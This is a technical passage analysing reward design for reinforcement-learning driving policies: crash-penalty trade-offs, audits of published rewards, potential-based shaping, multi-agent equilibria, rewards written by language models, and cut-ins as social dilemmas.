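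This policy's step length is unknown, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps a second, a common default in the game engine behind the simulator. On that assumption, the penalty for a crash equals the speed reward for a third of a second at top speed. The car receives the speed reward at every step but the crash penalty only once, so shorter steps make the penalty smaller relative to the total speed reward unless the designer rescales the speed term.

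The same conversion works for five more of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely:

| Simulated task | Reward for driving, or cost of delay | Crash penalty | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −1 a second | 1,500 at 1 m/s | 25 minutes of delay |
| Crossing junctions | −0.05 a second | 10 | 200 seconds of delay |
| The motorway policy above | Up to 30 a second | 10 | 0.33 seconds of driving |
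| Town driving, each action held for four frames | Up to 49 a second | 10 | 0.2 seconds of driving |
| Town driving from camera images | 600 a second at 60 km/h | 100 | 0.17 seconds of driving |
| Town driving with traffic lights | Up to 10 a second | 1 | 0.1 seconds of driving |

Comfort terms can also be expressed as seconds of delay. In the crowd-driving reward, the penalty for each step in which the car changes speed is 0.1, the same as for a tenth of a second of delay.

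The last column leaves out the reward that the car loses when a crash ends the drive. Under the four reward functions that reward driving, this loss is almost all that deters the car from crashing.

### The crash risk at which a cut-in stops paying

Suppose a car with the motorway reward makes one decision a second and has 30 seconds left to drive. It is behind a van at 60 km/h. The van will turn off in ten seconds, and the car can then speed up to 80 km/h. Alternatively, the car can cut into the next lane, overtake the van and drive at 80 km/h straight away, with some chance p of an immediate crash. Without discounting, the returns are:

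- staying behind the van: 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 1 = 25
- a successful cut-in: 30 × 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 30.25
- a crash: −0.25 − 10 = −10.25

Cutting in and staying are equally good when

p = (30.25 − 25)/(30.25 + 10.25) ≈ 13%.

A successful cut-in puts the car 56 metres further ahead, which saves 2.5 seconds at 80 km/h. The policy that maximises this reward cuts in even when the risk of a crash is as high as 13%. A comfort penalty of 0.5 for the sharp steering would lower that limit only to about 12%.

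Changing the crash penalty gives these limits:

| Crash penalty | Limit at one decision a second | Limit at 30 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.4% |

At one decision a second, raising the crash penalty from 10 to 1,000 lowers the highest crash risk the car will accept by a factor of about 25. At 30 decisions a second, the same change only halves this limit, because the car collects 30 times as much reward for speed. The top row shows that a poor balance between the speed reward and the crash penalty can, on its own, raise the limit only to about 17%. Even with no penalty, the car rejects a cut-in with a 20% crash risk, because it would lose the rest of the drive too often. Making the speed weight enormous has the same effect as removing the penalty, so the limit levels off at the same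 value.

### Sanity checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten of them closely. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four points to a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

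| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage particular behaviour instead of measuring outcomes? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | In 7 of 9 rewards, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| How much crash risk does it allow? | All 9 allow more than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Do trained policies exploit loopholes in it? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing policy lost time by keeping to the middle of the track |
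| Does it leave out something important? | No count; passenger comfort is one example |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count; one example is a crash penalty combined with a charge for repairs |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Does the paper fully describe the task? | Only 1 of 10 does |

The second and third checks compare a drive that reaches its destination, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car never moves. Knox and colleagues estimated each drive's undiscounted return under nine of the ten reward functions. They left out the tenth because collisions seemed impossible in its task.

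One of the town-driving policies had to get through a roundabout, on a route that Knox and colleagues assumed was 125 metres long. Completing the route at the most highly rewarded speed earns a total reward of 1,225, crashing halfway earns 601.5 and staying parked earns −50. The crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to more than 660 before staying parked scored higher than crashing halfway.

Only the junction and crowd-driving rewards score a crash below staying parked. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate q at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

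G(parked) = q·G(success) + (1 − q)·G(crash).

This calculation is the same as the one for the cut-in, except that the alternative is staying parked instead of staying in lane. At the junction, the returns are −1 for staying parked, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash, which gives q = 0.835. Attempting the crossing therefore has a higher expected return than waiting as long as fewer than one attempt in six ends in a crash. With crossings of about 20 metres, that limit is equivalent to one crash every 0.11 km.

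In the crowd, the indifference point is 0.962, or one crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues give the return for this crash as −515.71, but their result matches the −2,342 that the reward formula gives. Even this stricter reward favours driving at 2,000 times the crash rate they estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17, which implies that those drivers crash about once every 2,000 km.

The comparison with human drivers is rough because the simulated routes cover only the most dangerous few metres of a journey, while the human figures include long uneventful stretches and count only crashes reported to the police. The result also depends on the time limit. In the junction task with blocked views, the limit is 60 seconds instead of 20, so a car that stays parked loses 3 points instead of 1. If the crossing itself is unchanged, the indifference point falls to one crash every 47 metres, even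 though the crash penalty is the same. Even with these caveats, one crash in six crossings is a very high rate.

An indifference point also does not predict how a trained policy will drive. Knox and colleagues did not train any policies, and a policy that maximises its return will avoid every crash it can avoid without giving up other reward, however small the crash penalty. A low penalty matters when driving safely takes longer, as it does when a car has to decide whether to cut in.

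Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every reward term in money to avoid arbitrary weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If an hour of travel time is worth $20, the 2.5 seconds saved by the cut-in are worth about 1.4 cents. The cut-in is then worthwhile only if its chance of killing someone is below about one in 800 million, and counting injuries and damage would lower that threshold further. Penalties of this size bring back the noise from rare crashes that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described.

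### A designer's account of tuning

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) describe two rewards they abandoned while training a car on a four-lane motorway in highway-env. They first rewarded the car for every second it moved at any positive speed. It learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously. When they gave it a large reward for high speed instead, it accelerated constantly and soon crashed.

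With a smaller speed reward, the car learned to change lanes to avoid crashes, but then it kept switching between two or three empty lanes. Adding a reward for staying in the right-hand lane stopped this. The final weights were 0.5 for each step spent accelerating or at top speed, 0.3 for each step in the right-hand lane and −1 for a collision, so two steps of acceleration cancel out the crash penalty.

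Srinivasan and colleagues give a designer's account rather than a controlled comparison, and they do not report the earlier weights, the discount factor or how often each version crashed. The speed weight may not fully explain the early crashes, because a larger speed reward also raises the value of the driving time lost in a crash. A short horizon, which discounts most of that loss, or unfinished training could have contributed. The endless lane changes are easier to explain, since without the right-lane reward no term favoured one empty lane over another. They were pointless rather than aggressive, because no other vehicle had to brake.

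### Rewarding only progress along the route

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) provides a more careful comparison. It starts from Roach, an earlier driving policy for the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward adds up terms for how closely the car matches a target speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules set these targets.

Early in training, the car sometimes learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward without risking a collision. Lights in CARLA stay red for much longer than green, so the car could earn more reward by skipping the green phase and waiting for the next red. Most policies eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching green lights.

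Another failure involved forced lane changes. Training ended the drive if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the lane chosen by a route planner, which ignored traffic and placed lane changes at fixed points. If another vehicle was coming up in the target lane, the car had to stop and wait, even on a fast road. Often it did not stop, and the two collided. Lowering the weight on speed would not have removed the pressure to change lanes, because that pressure came from the route rule.

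Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step. Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule and less than 1 if it does not. For example, the speeding factor falls to zero at 8 km/h over the limit. Collisions and other serious violations end the drive, and T subtracts one more point for a collision or a red light. The car can earn at most 100 points on a route, so it gains nothing by waiting at lights.

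They compared the two rewards with five training runs each, using a driving score that combines route completion with deductions for violations. The outcome depended on the mini-batch size, the number of samples behind each update of the network:

| Reward | Score with 256 samples per update | Score with 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's weighted sum | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

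With the larger batches, cars trained on Roach's reward got stuck on many routes, standing still while scoring well on position and heading. The two rewards' best results differ by no more than the normal variation between runs. The simpler reward's advantage is that it keeps working as training grows.

Jaeger and colleagues used this to train on 300 million samples, 30 times as many as before, and reached a score of 64. Their reproduction of Roach scored 22 and collided with other vehicles about seven times as often. The reward explains only part of that gap, because the final policy also had a wider view of the road and different training settings. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with advance information about the test scenarios, scored 73 and had half the final policy's rate of vehicle collisions. None of these tests covered high-speed motorway driving.

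The new reward has no speed bonus, so without discounting, a cut-in that only saves time is not worth any risk. But Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to make the car hurry. They use γ = 0.99 at ten decisions a second, which gives a horizon of ten seconds. With that horizon, the cut-in past the van early in a one-kilometre route is worth taking at a crash risk of up to about 15%, slightly above the limit under the motorway reward.

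One of the soft penalties discourages cutting in. If a car's time-to-collision with another vehicle falls below one second, the car earns only half its normal reward for the next 50 seconds. It loses more reward this way than it gains from the cut-in, even if nobody crashes. But a tight cut-in at matching speeds avoids the penalty.

Aggressive driving arose more directly in the nuPlan simulator, where scenes last 15 seconds and a car that finishes its route early has almost no reward left to lose by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies there drove aggressively for short-term progress and did less to avoid collisions. They responded by turning 60 of the 100 available points into a survival bonus, spread evenly over the scene. A car that crashes after ten seconds then loses 20 points of bonus, even if it has already reached its goal. They don't report how much aggressive driving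 there was before or after the change.

The nuPlan results also show that a weighted sum can work well. The route-completion policy scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, slightly below a rule-based planner's 92.8 and 92.1. A version trained on a weighted sum of progress, time-to-collision, comfort and speed compliance, with the benchmark's own weights and twice as much data, scored 93.9 and 93.1. The same approach made results worse in CARLA because cars learned to stand still. Cars in nuPlan start each scene at the speed of a human driver, which makes this behaviour much easier to avoid.

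### When safety terms make a car crawl

Standing still is the extreme form of an over-cautious policy. According to Li and colleagues, a more common form is following other cars at low speed. This can happen when designers combine safety terms with rewards for behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, because the car earns the lane reward without the risk of overtaking. Jaeger and colleagues mention a simpler case, a reward that contained only penalties for collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move.

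A crash penalty can also make a car too cautious, even when its size is reasonable. With a penalty of 1,000 and one decision a second, cutting in past the van increases the expected reward if the crash risk is below 0.5%. A half-trained policy that crashes in 5% of its attempts loses about 46 points per attempt compared with staying behind the van, so it learns to stay there. It then gets no more practice at merging and never reaches the skill level, such as a crash risk of 0.1%, at which each cut-in would gain about four points.

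Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its full value as the car improves. They tested neither remedy. If training stops too soon, the second could leave the car driving aggressively, as it learned to do when the penalty was small.

A designer can also set a limit on crashes instead of a penalty for each one. Li and colleagues describe methods that maximise the return while keeping the expected level of safety violations below a chosen threshold. Some of these methods adjust the weight on violations automatically during training. The designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but can state it directly as a crash rate.

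### Assertive robotaxis

Operators of commercial self-driving cars also worry about excessive caution. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at the robotaxi company Waymo, said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, The Wall Street Journal, 2025). Waymo had therefore been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he said was necessary to expand in San Francisco.

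Passengers noticed that Waymo's cars hesitated less, passed obstacles more closely and overtook more quickly, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025). The presenter of WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also mentioned abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

Ludwick described the driving style Waymo wanted, not how it trained the software. Outsiders cannot see the company's training rewards, so they cannot tell whether the change came from new reward weights, hand-written rules or different training data. The cars' behaviour is therefore not evidence for any link between reward design and aggressive driving.

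## Reward shaping and what it leaves unchanged

Designers add many terms to a driving reward that passengers don't value for their own sake, because the real goal, such as arriving safely, gives the learning algorithm too little to go on. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for riding towards its goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

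The motorway reward with an overtaking bonus has the same weakness in principle, because a car could overtake a van, drop back and overtake it again. The loophole is harmless only because, with these weights, the car would lose more speed reward by slowing down than it would gain from another bonus.

### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the situation is. When the car moves from s to the next situation s′, it receives the extra reward

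F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Without discounting, the shaping reward is +3 for a step forward and -3 for a step back, so riding in a full circle earns no net shaping reward.

The proof takes a few lines. Over an endless drive through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

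Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so it cancels, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only the starting potential is left, and no policy can influence where the drive starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping changes the best policy in some tasks.

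The guarantee holds only if Φ is zero wherever a drive truly ends, which is easy to get wrong in code. If the potential rises from 0 to 10 along a route and the car crashes halfway, the last step should subtract the 5 points the car has gained. If the code omits this subtraction, the car keeps the points, and crashing halfway looks better than staying parked.

The γ in F must also match the one used in training. If F contains a different number g, the sum becomes

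−Φ(s₀) + (g − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …],

which means that the car also earns (g − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. That is an ordinary reward for being in situations with a high potential, and it can change which policy is best.

### What a potential can speed up

In the earlier example of a cut-in followed by a queue, cutting in was worth +3.0 at γ = 0.9. Suppose a designer knows that the new lane tends to queue and gives it a potential of −10, with 0 for the old lane. The car loses 9 points as it moves over. It then gets 1 point back for every second it stays in the new lane, and those points have a discounted total of exactly 9. If it leaves the lane, it gets the rest back at once. The cut-in is still worth +3.0, so a fully trained policy still makes it.

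At γ = 0.99, the same cut-in is worth −7.5, and shaping can help the algorithm discover this sooner. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value function V*, the return that the best policy would achieve from each situation. With Φ = V*, the expected total reward is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The car would then lose 7.5 points as soon as it cut in, so the algorithm would not have to connect the manoeuvre with 20 seconds of slow traffic. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the problem. In practice the potential is a rough estimate, such as the negative of the remaining distance, and a poor estimate can slow learning.

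Potential-based shaping can reduce the noise that comes with a long horizon, but it doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't fix a reward whose best policy is aggressive. If the reward weights speed so heavily relative to crashes that a cut-in is worth a 13% crash risk, the cut-in is still worth that risk under every potential.

Deliberately using a different discount factor in F than in training can discourage a short-sighted policy from cutting in. If training uses γ = 0.9 but F uses g = 1, the car loses 10 points on entering the lane that queues and gets nothing back while it stays there. The value of the cut-in falls from +3.0 to −7.0. This works only because it changes the goal, so it depends on the designer choosing the right potential.

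### Several learners

A similar guarantee holds when several drivers are learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria. If every other driver's policy is fixed, shaping changes driver i's return by −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever that driver does, so its best response stays the same. This holds for each driver, whether one or all of them receive shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result and its converse, that other kinds of shaping can change the equilibria of some games.

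Shaping can change which equilibrium the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it has the same effect as starting a learner's table of value estimates at the potential Φ(s) instead of zero. For a single learner, the starting values affect how long learning takes. When several learn together, the starting values also affect what each learner tries early on, and therefore what the others learn to expect.

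They demonstrated this with a small game for two learners. The first learner chooses between a safe option, which pays 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, each learner picks one of two actions, and both score 10 if the actions match and −10 if they differ. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risk and matching. Across 100 repetitions, learners without shaping settled on matching 72% of the time. With a potential that favoured matching, they did so every time. With a potential that favoured mismatching, they never settled on matching and ended up playing safe, because mismatching is not an equilibrium and no potential can make it one.

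A fourth group instead received a fixed bonus of 10 for taking the risk and a further 30 for mismatching. Mismatching then earned 30 in total, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for playing safe, and this group did learn to mismatch.

Traffic has similar choices between equilibria, such as who goes first at a side road. In Sisask and colleagues' tests, the cars often settled on the unlawful order. A potential that favoured the lawful order might steer learners towards it without changing what counts as good driving, but nobody appears to have tried this with driving policies. The potential could not remove an equilibrium in which one driver forces its way in and the other always brakes, so learners might still settle on that one.

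### Penalties that change the goal

Designers who want fewer cut-ins usually add a penalty that changes the best policy. The simplest is a fixed penalty for each lane change. In the example of the car stuck behind a van, a cut-in with no crash risk gains 5.25 points. To prevent it, the additional penalty would have to exceed 5.25 points, which is 21 times the 0.25 points the car already loses. A penalty that large would also stop the car from overtaking on an empty road, where the time saved is the same.

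A more elaborate version comes from Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Differential Reward*. At each step, a car receives

r_freq = −exp(−0.75t),

where t is the time since its last lane change, presumably in seconds. The penalty starts at 1 and falls to about 0.1 after three seconds. With ten decisions a second, it adds up to about 14 points for a single lane change. A second lane change one second later resets the clock and adds only about 7. The formula is meant to discourage frequent lane changes, but it makes the second of two quick changes cheaper than one made on its own.

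*LA-RL* (2025) describes a different motorway reward, with a bonus for changing lanes to find space that becomes a penalty if the changes are so frequent that the car swings from side to side. Neither formula distinguishes a cut-in from a move into an empty lane.

Penalties based on time-to-collision come closer to the danger itself. Han and colleagues use

r_safe = −1 + exp(1/3 − 1/TTC)

for any vehicle whose time-to-collision with the one ahead, TTC, is below three seconds. The result is −0.15 at two seconds, −0.49 at one second and −0.81 at half a second. Because the sum covers every vehicle in the area, it includes the driver behind a car that has just cut in. In the van example, one step with the follower at one second would cancel the gain from a cut-in if this term had a weight of about 11. A penalty that considers only the vehicles ahead of the learning car would miss the follower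 altogether.

Turning this penalty into a potential would defeat its purpose, because the car would lose points for cutting in and get them back as soon as the follower had braked and restored the gap.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that, in dense simulated traffic, a policy trained with the full reward, which includes a risk term, had a collision rate of 38.8%, compared with 61.9% and 62.7% for policies trained with two simpler rewards. It achieved this without driving much more slowly, averaging 2.78 m/s, compared with 2.42 and 2.91 m/s for the other two. But all three policies drove at only about 10 km/h, and more than a third of drives with the full reward still ended in a collision.

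Rewards can also discourage late lane changes. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* adds a reward for progress towards each car's goal position. According to the paper, this encourages timely lane changes and reduces "late, aggressive corrections". The designers divide the progress by the car's speed so that fast cars have no advantage. With this division, the total reward for progress no longer depends only on where the car starts and finishes, so the shaping guarantee does not cover it.

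### Hybrid Differential Reward

Han and colleagues designed their reward for cars that make ten decisions a second. In a tenth of a second, a car that accelerates at 1 m/s² instead of holding its speed travels only 5 millimetres further and ends up 0.1 m/s faster. Under highway-env's speed reward, that extra speed adds 0.004 points, which random variation in the traffic can easily hide. If the car stays that much faster, the gain adds up to about 1 point over an effective horizon of 250 steps, but the algorithm has to detect it among all the other rewards in those 25 seconds. Ordinary potential-based shaping has the same weakness, because the potential also barely changes in a tenth of a second.

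Their solution, Hybrid Differential Reward, combines two terms. The first uses the potential

φ = exp(−(x_goal − x)²/2σ²)/(ζ|y_targ − y| + 1),

where x is the car's position along the road, y is its lane, σ is 60 and ζ is 1. The potential is highest at the goal and halves if the car is one lane away from its target lane. The reward is the rate at which φ changes, dφ/dt. The second term depends only on the action. It is 1 if the car accelerates, or if it holds its speed at 28 m/s or more, and 0 otherwise.

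The two terms have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their sum has a weight of 10. The full reward adds the average speed of all vehicles and the two penalties described above. As printed, the formulas would reward collisions and movement away from the target lane, presumably because of two sign errors.

Han and colleagues tested the reward in SUMO on a 250-metre, one-way road with four lanes. The traffic mixed learning cars with simulated human drivers that followed standard formulas. Each vehicle was equally likely to need to turn left, go straight on or turn right, so many had to change lanes before the end of the road. The comparison included a conventional reward based on speed and safety, that reward with a running average subtracted to reduce noise, and the hybrid reward with the same subtraction.

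They trained policies with three multi-agent algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it learns | Result with the hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Combines each car's value estimates into one for the group | Highest speed and success rate; the only reward with collisions near zero |
| MAPPO | PPO for several cars | The only reward that produced a working policy |
| MADDPG | A policy and a critic for each car | Best final score, but unstable training under every reward |

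With QMIX, learning levelled off after about 600,000 steps. The hybrid reward also did best when a planner used it to search possible futures instead of training a policy. Subtracting the running average from the hybrid reward worsened the results, and with MADDPG this version had the highest collision rate, at 0.145 an hour.

These results are good evidence that the complete reward is easier to learn from in this simulation. The evidence about cut-ins is weaker, because Han and colleagues report time-to-collision and the interval between lane changes but not how hard following vehicles had to brake. They also did not test either of the two terms without the other.

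### Where the guarantee stops

Han and colleagues prove that their first term, which has the standard form γφ(s′) − φ(s), leaves the best policy unchanged. They then define an objective that consists only of the discounted sum of this term, and describe maximising it as seeking the largest gain in potential. But over an endless drive that sum is −φ(s₀) for every policy, so a careful merge, a cut-in and standing still all score the same. The term can help a car learn a goal, but other terms must supply that goal.

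The implemented version instead uses the plain rate of change, approximately (φ(s′) − φ(s))/Δt, without γ. This is the mismatch described earlier, with g = 1. Since training uses γ = 0.996, the leftover reward is 0.004φ a step, which becomes 0.36φ after dividing by the step length of 0.1 seconds and applying the weights. The car therefore earns up to 0.36 points a step for being near its goal and in the right lane.

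The potential at the end of the road has a larger effect. Lu and colleagues' proof requires the potential to be zero where a drive ends, but in this case it is highest there. If it isn't reset to zero when the drive ends, a car that finishes in its target lane earns about 45 points more than one that finishes a lane away, and the lane-change penalty offsets only about 12 of those points. The reward averages both figures over all the learning cars, so the comparison holds for any number of them. The designers may want this effect, since cars should reach the correct lane, but it also gives a car a strong reason to force a late lane change, with the time-to-collision penalty as the main deterrent.

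The guarantee does not cover the second term. A car earns 1 point for each step in which it accelerates, so if it brakes for a second to let another car merge, it gives up 10 points. At the start of the road, a car travelling at 10 m/s in its target lane earns about a thousand times as much from this term as from the first. At 20 m/s, the first term is larger only between about 20 and 110 metres from the goal.

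The second term also has the same flaw as the reward in the bicycle example. A car that holds a steady 15 m/s behind another earns nothing from it, while one that alternates between accelerating and braking earns a point every other step and gets no further. The trained policies do not seem to have exploited this much, since Han and colleagues found that they drove smoothly. But they found this using the complete reward, which includes penalties for all vehicles, and the proof does not imply it.

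### Rewards written by language models

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write or supply driving rewards. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), Anvar, Chen and colleagues trained one car among scripted traffic in highway-env. A small language model scored each action from 0 to 10, and the score became part of the reward. The model received only the car's speed and time-to-collision in its own lane, before and after the action, so the score could not reflect the action's effect on a driver behind.

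They combined the simulator's reward R with the score s, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, in three ways: adding them, averaging them, and adding the score after subtracting 0.5. These are the results on the motorway after 50,000 training steps:

| Reward | Drives without a collision | Lane changes per drive | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's reward only | 89% | 4.47 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B, added | 91% | 2.07 | 0.32 |
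| Qwen3-14B, averaged | 57% | 7.83 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, centred | 80% | 8.22 | 0.70 |
| Gemma3-12B, added | 95% | 2.45 | 0.23 |
| Gemma3-12B, averaged | 99% | 1.15 | 0.26 |
| Gemma3-12B, centred | 97% | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The three methods of combining the rewards are almost the same. The average is (R + s)/2. The centred version, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is also (R + s)/2, and the added version is twice that, so all three have the same best policy. Anvar and colleagues describe the averaged Qwen policy as more aggressive and attribute the differences partly to how they combined the rewards. If the code matches the description, though, the gap between 57% and 80%, the figures for the two identical rewards, comes from chance in training or in the language model's scores. The gap between either figure and the added version's 91% comes from chance or the scale of the reward.

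The finding that the Gemma policies drive cautiously is more reliable. They were slower than the policy trained without a language model in all 18 combinations of road, training length and method. Anvar and colleagues point out that these policies' low collision rates are partly an artefact, because faster traffic soon leaves a slow car behind on an empty road.

Language models can also write the reward as code. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, had GPT-4o write rewards and choose a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that grow harder. They trained one car to overtake on a multi-lane road in CARLA, among vehicles driven by the simulator's autopilot, and tested each policy 100 times at each traffic density:

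| Training method | Collisions in light traffic | Collisions in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reward written by an expert | 20% | 38% |
| Language model's first draft | 27% | 52% |
| The same after five revisions | 15% | 30% |
| Curriculum designed by an expert | 8% | 23% |
| LearningFlow, an earlier automated method | 4% | 15% |
| Peng and colleagues' full method | 1% | 7% |

The first draft of the reward performed worse than the expert's reward, and the gap was larger in dense traffic. Revision helped, but each revision followed a complete training run, while the expert's reward apparently got only one run. The full method also tried five combinations of reward and curriculum at each stage and kept the best, so its 7% cannot be credited to the reward alone. Peng and colleagues describe one merge in which the car moved over after a driver behind had begun to slow, but they do not report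 how often it forced others to brake.

The original shaping guarantee also doesn't cover rewards that change during training, because its proofs assume a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko address this limitation in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*.

Results for other code-writing systems are worse. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports collision rates of 77% and 93% for two policies trained on rewards written by language models. Both policies are baselines in a paper that promotes a rival method, and the collisions happened at about 0.5 km/h, so many may have been slight contacts.

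One reason for such failures may be that language models are poor at balancing speed and safety. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for a fleet of automated cars on a motorway. They scored each reward from −1 to 1 by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated drives matched the intended reward's ranking. A realistic written description of the goal produced a score of 0.94 when the goal was to maximise average speed, but only 0.27 when it was to trade speed against safe distances. A much more detailed description of the trade-off lowered the score to 0.17. Their own method, in which the language model compares imagined drives instead of writing the reward, scored −0.03 and 0.20 on the same trade-off. They did not train policies on these rewards, so it is unknown whether the errors would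 have made the cars more aggressive or more timid.

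## Why a far-sighted but self-interested driver can still cut in

A longer horizon and a larger crash penalty discourage a cut-in that is likely to hurt the driver who makes it. They have no effect on a cut-in that leaves only the drivers behind worse off.

### A cut-in that costs only other drivers

Suppose again that a car makes one decision a second and its reward is its speed in metres per second. Cutting in makes it 2 m/s faster for five seconds, with no risk of a crash and no queue afterwards. Three cars behind it each travel 1 m/s slower for ten seconds. The driver gains 10 metres and the followers lose 30 between them, so the group loses 20.

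The discounted value of the cut-in to the driver is

V = 2(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴),

which is positive at every discount factor. In the earlier example, where the driver ended up in a queue, a horizon longer than 17 seconds was enough to prevent the cut-in. Here no horizon is long enough, because the driver has no later loss to foresee.

The decision changes only if the reward includes the followers' losses. If the driver counts them at a weight w, the undiscounted value of cutting in is 10 − 30w, which is negative when w is above 1/3. With discounting, the weight has to exceed

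w = 2/(3(1 + γ⁵)).

| γ | Driver's gain | Followers' loss | Weight needed to prevent the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 28.7 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |

A short horizon therefore makes a considerate driver count the followers' losses less relative to its own gain, because those losses last longer. A weight of 0.45 prevents the cut-in at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.8. Delays raise the weight needed. If the slowdown reaches the three followers after one, two and three seconds, the weight needed at γ = 0.9 rises from 0.42 to 0.52.

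### A social dilemma among strangers

Suppose each of the four drivers gets one chance to cut in on the other three. A driver who cuts in gains 10 metres, whatever the others do. If all four do it, each gains 10 metres and loses 30, so everyone ends up 20 metres further back than if nobody had cut in. Game theorists call this a social dilemma.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) applies a formal test for such dilemmas, from the sociologists Macy and Flache, to a lane-changer and the driver affected by the change. Each can cooperate or defect, so each has four possible payoffs: R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

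If the other three drivers in the example all act alike, each driver faces R = 0, P = −20, T = 10 and S = −30. These payoffs pass the test for a dilemma because one cut-in delays several cars. With only one follower, P would be 10 − 10 = 0, the same as R, and the test would fail. The cut-in would then move 10 metres from one driver to the other without making the pair worse off.

*Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers* (2020) finds a similar conflict in a simple simulation of a single-lane road. Some drivers stay in line, while others overtake whenever they can. Overtaking creates a dilemma at intermediate traffic densities when drivers rarely slow down at random. The main cause is the sharp braking when a car finishes overtaking, which also proved essential to the dilemma in versions of the model with gentler changes of speed.

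In many social dilemmas, people cooperate because they expect to meet again. Suppose the same four drivers repeat the game, with a probability δ of another round each time, and that after one cut-in everybody cuts in for ever. A driver who cuts in gains 10 metres now and loses 20 in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if

20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10,

which means that δ must be at least 1/3. This is the same number as the weight on others' losses, and for the same reason: both thresholds equal the driver's gain divided by the total harm, 10/30.

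On a motorway, the chance that the same drivers will meet again and recognise each other is far below a third. Even a meeting the next day would be thousands of times further away than the horizon of a typical driving policy. A simulated car that observes only positions and speeds also cannot identify which of its neighbours cut in on it a minute ago. Retaliation is more plausible in a traffic jam, where neighbours stay together for longer, but blocking another car's merge can delay more people.

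Human drivers also face police, fines and honking from other drivers, which are absent from a simulator unless somebody adds them. Cars that all use the same neural network can still learn to cut in if the algorithm credits each action only with the reward of the car that took it.

### The same trade-off in MOBIL

MOBIL, the lane-change rule from highway-env, expresses this trade-off in one line. As *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) gives it, a car changes lanes if

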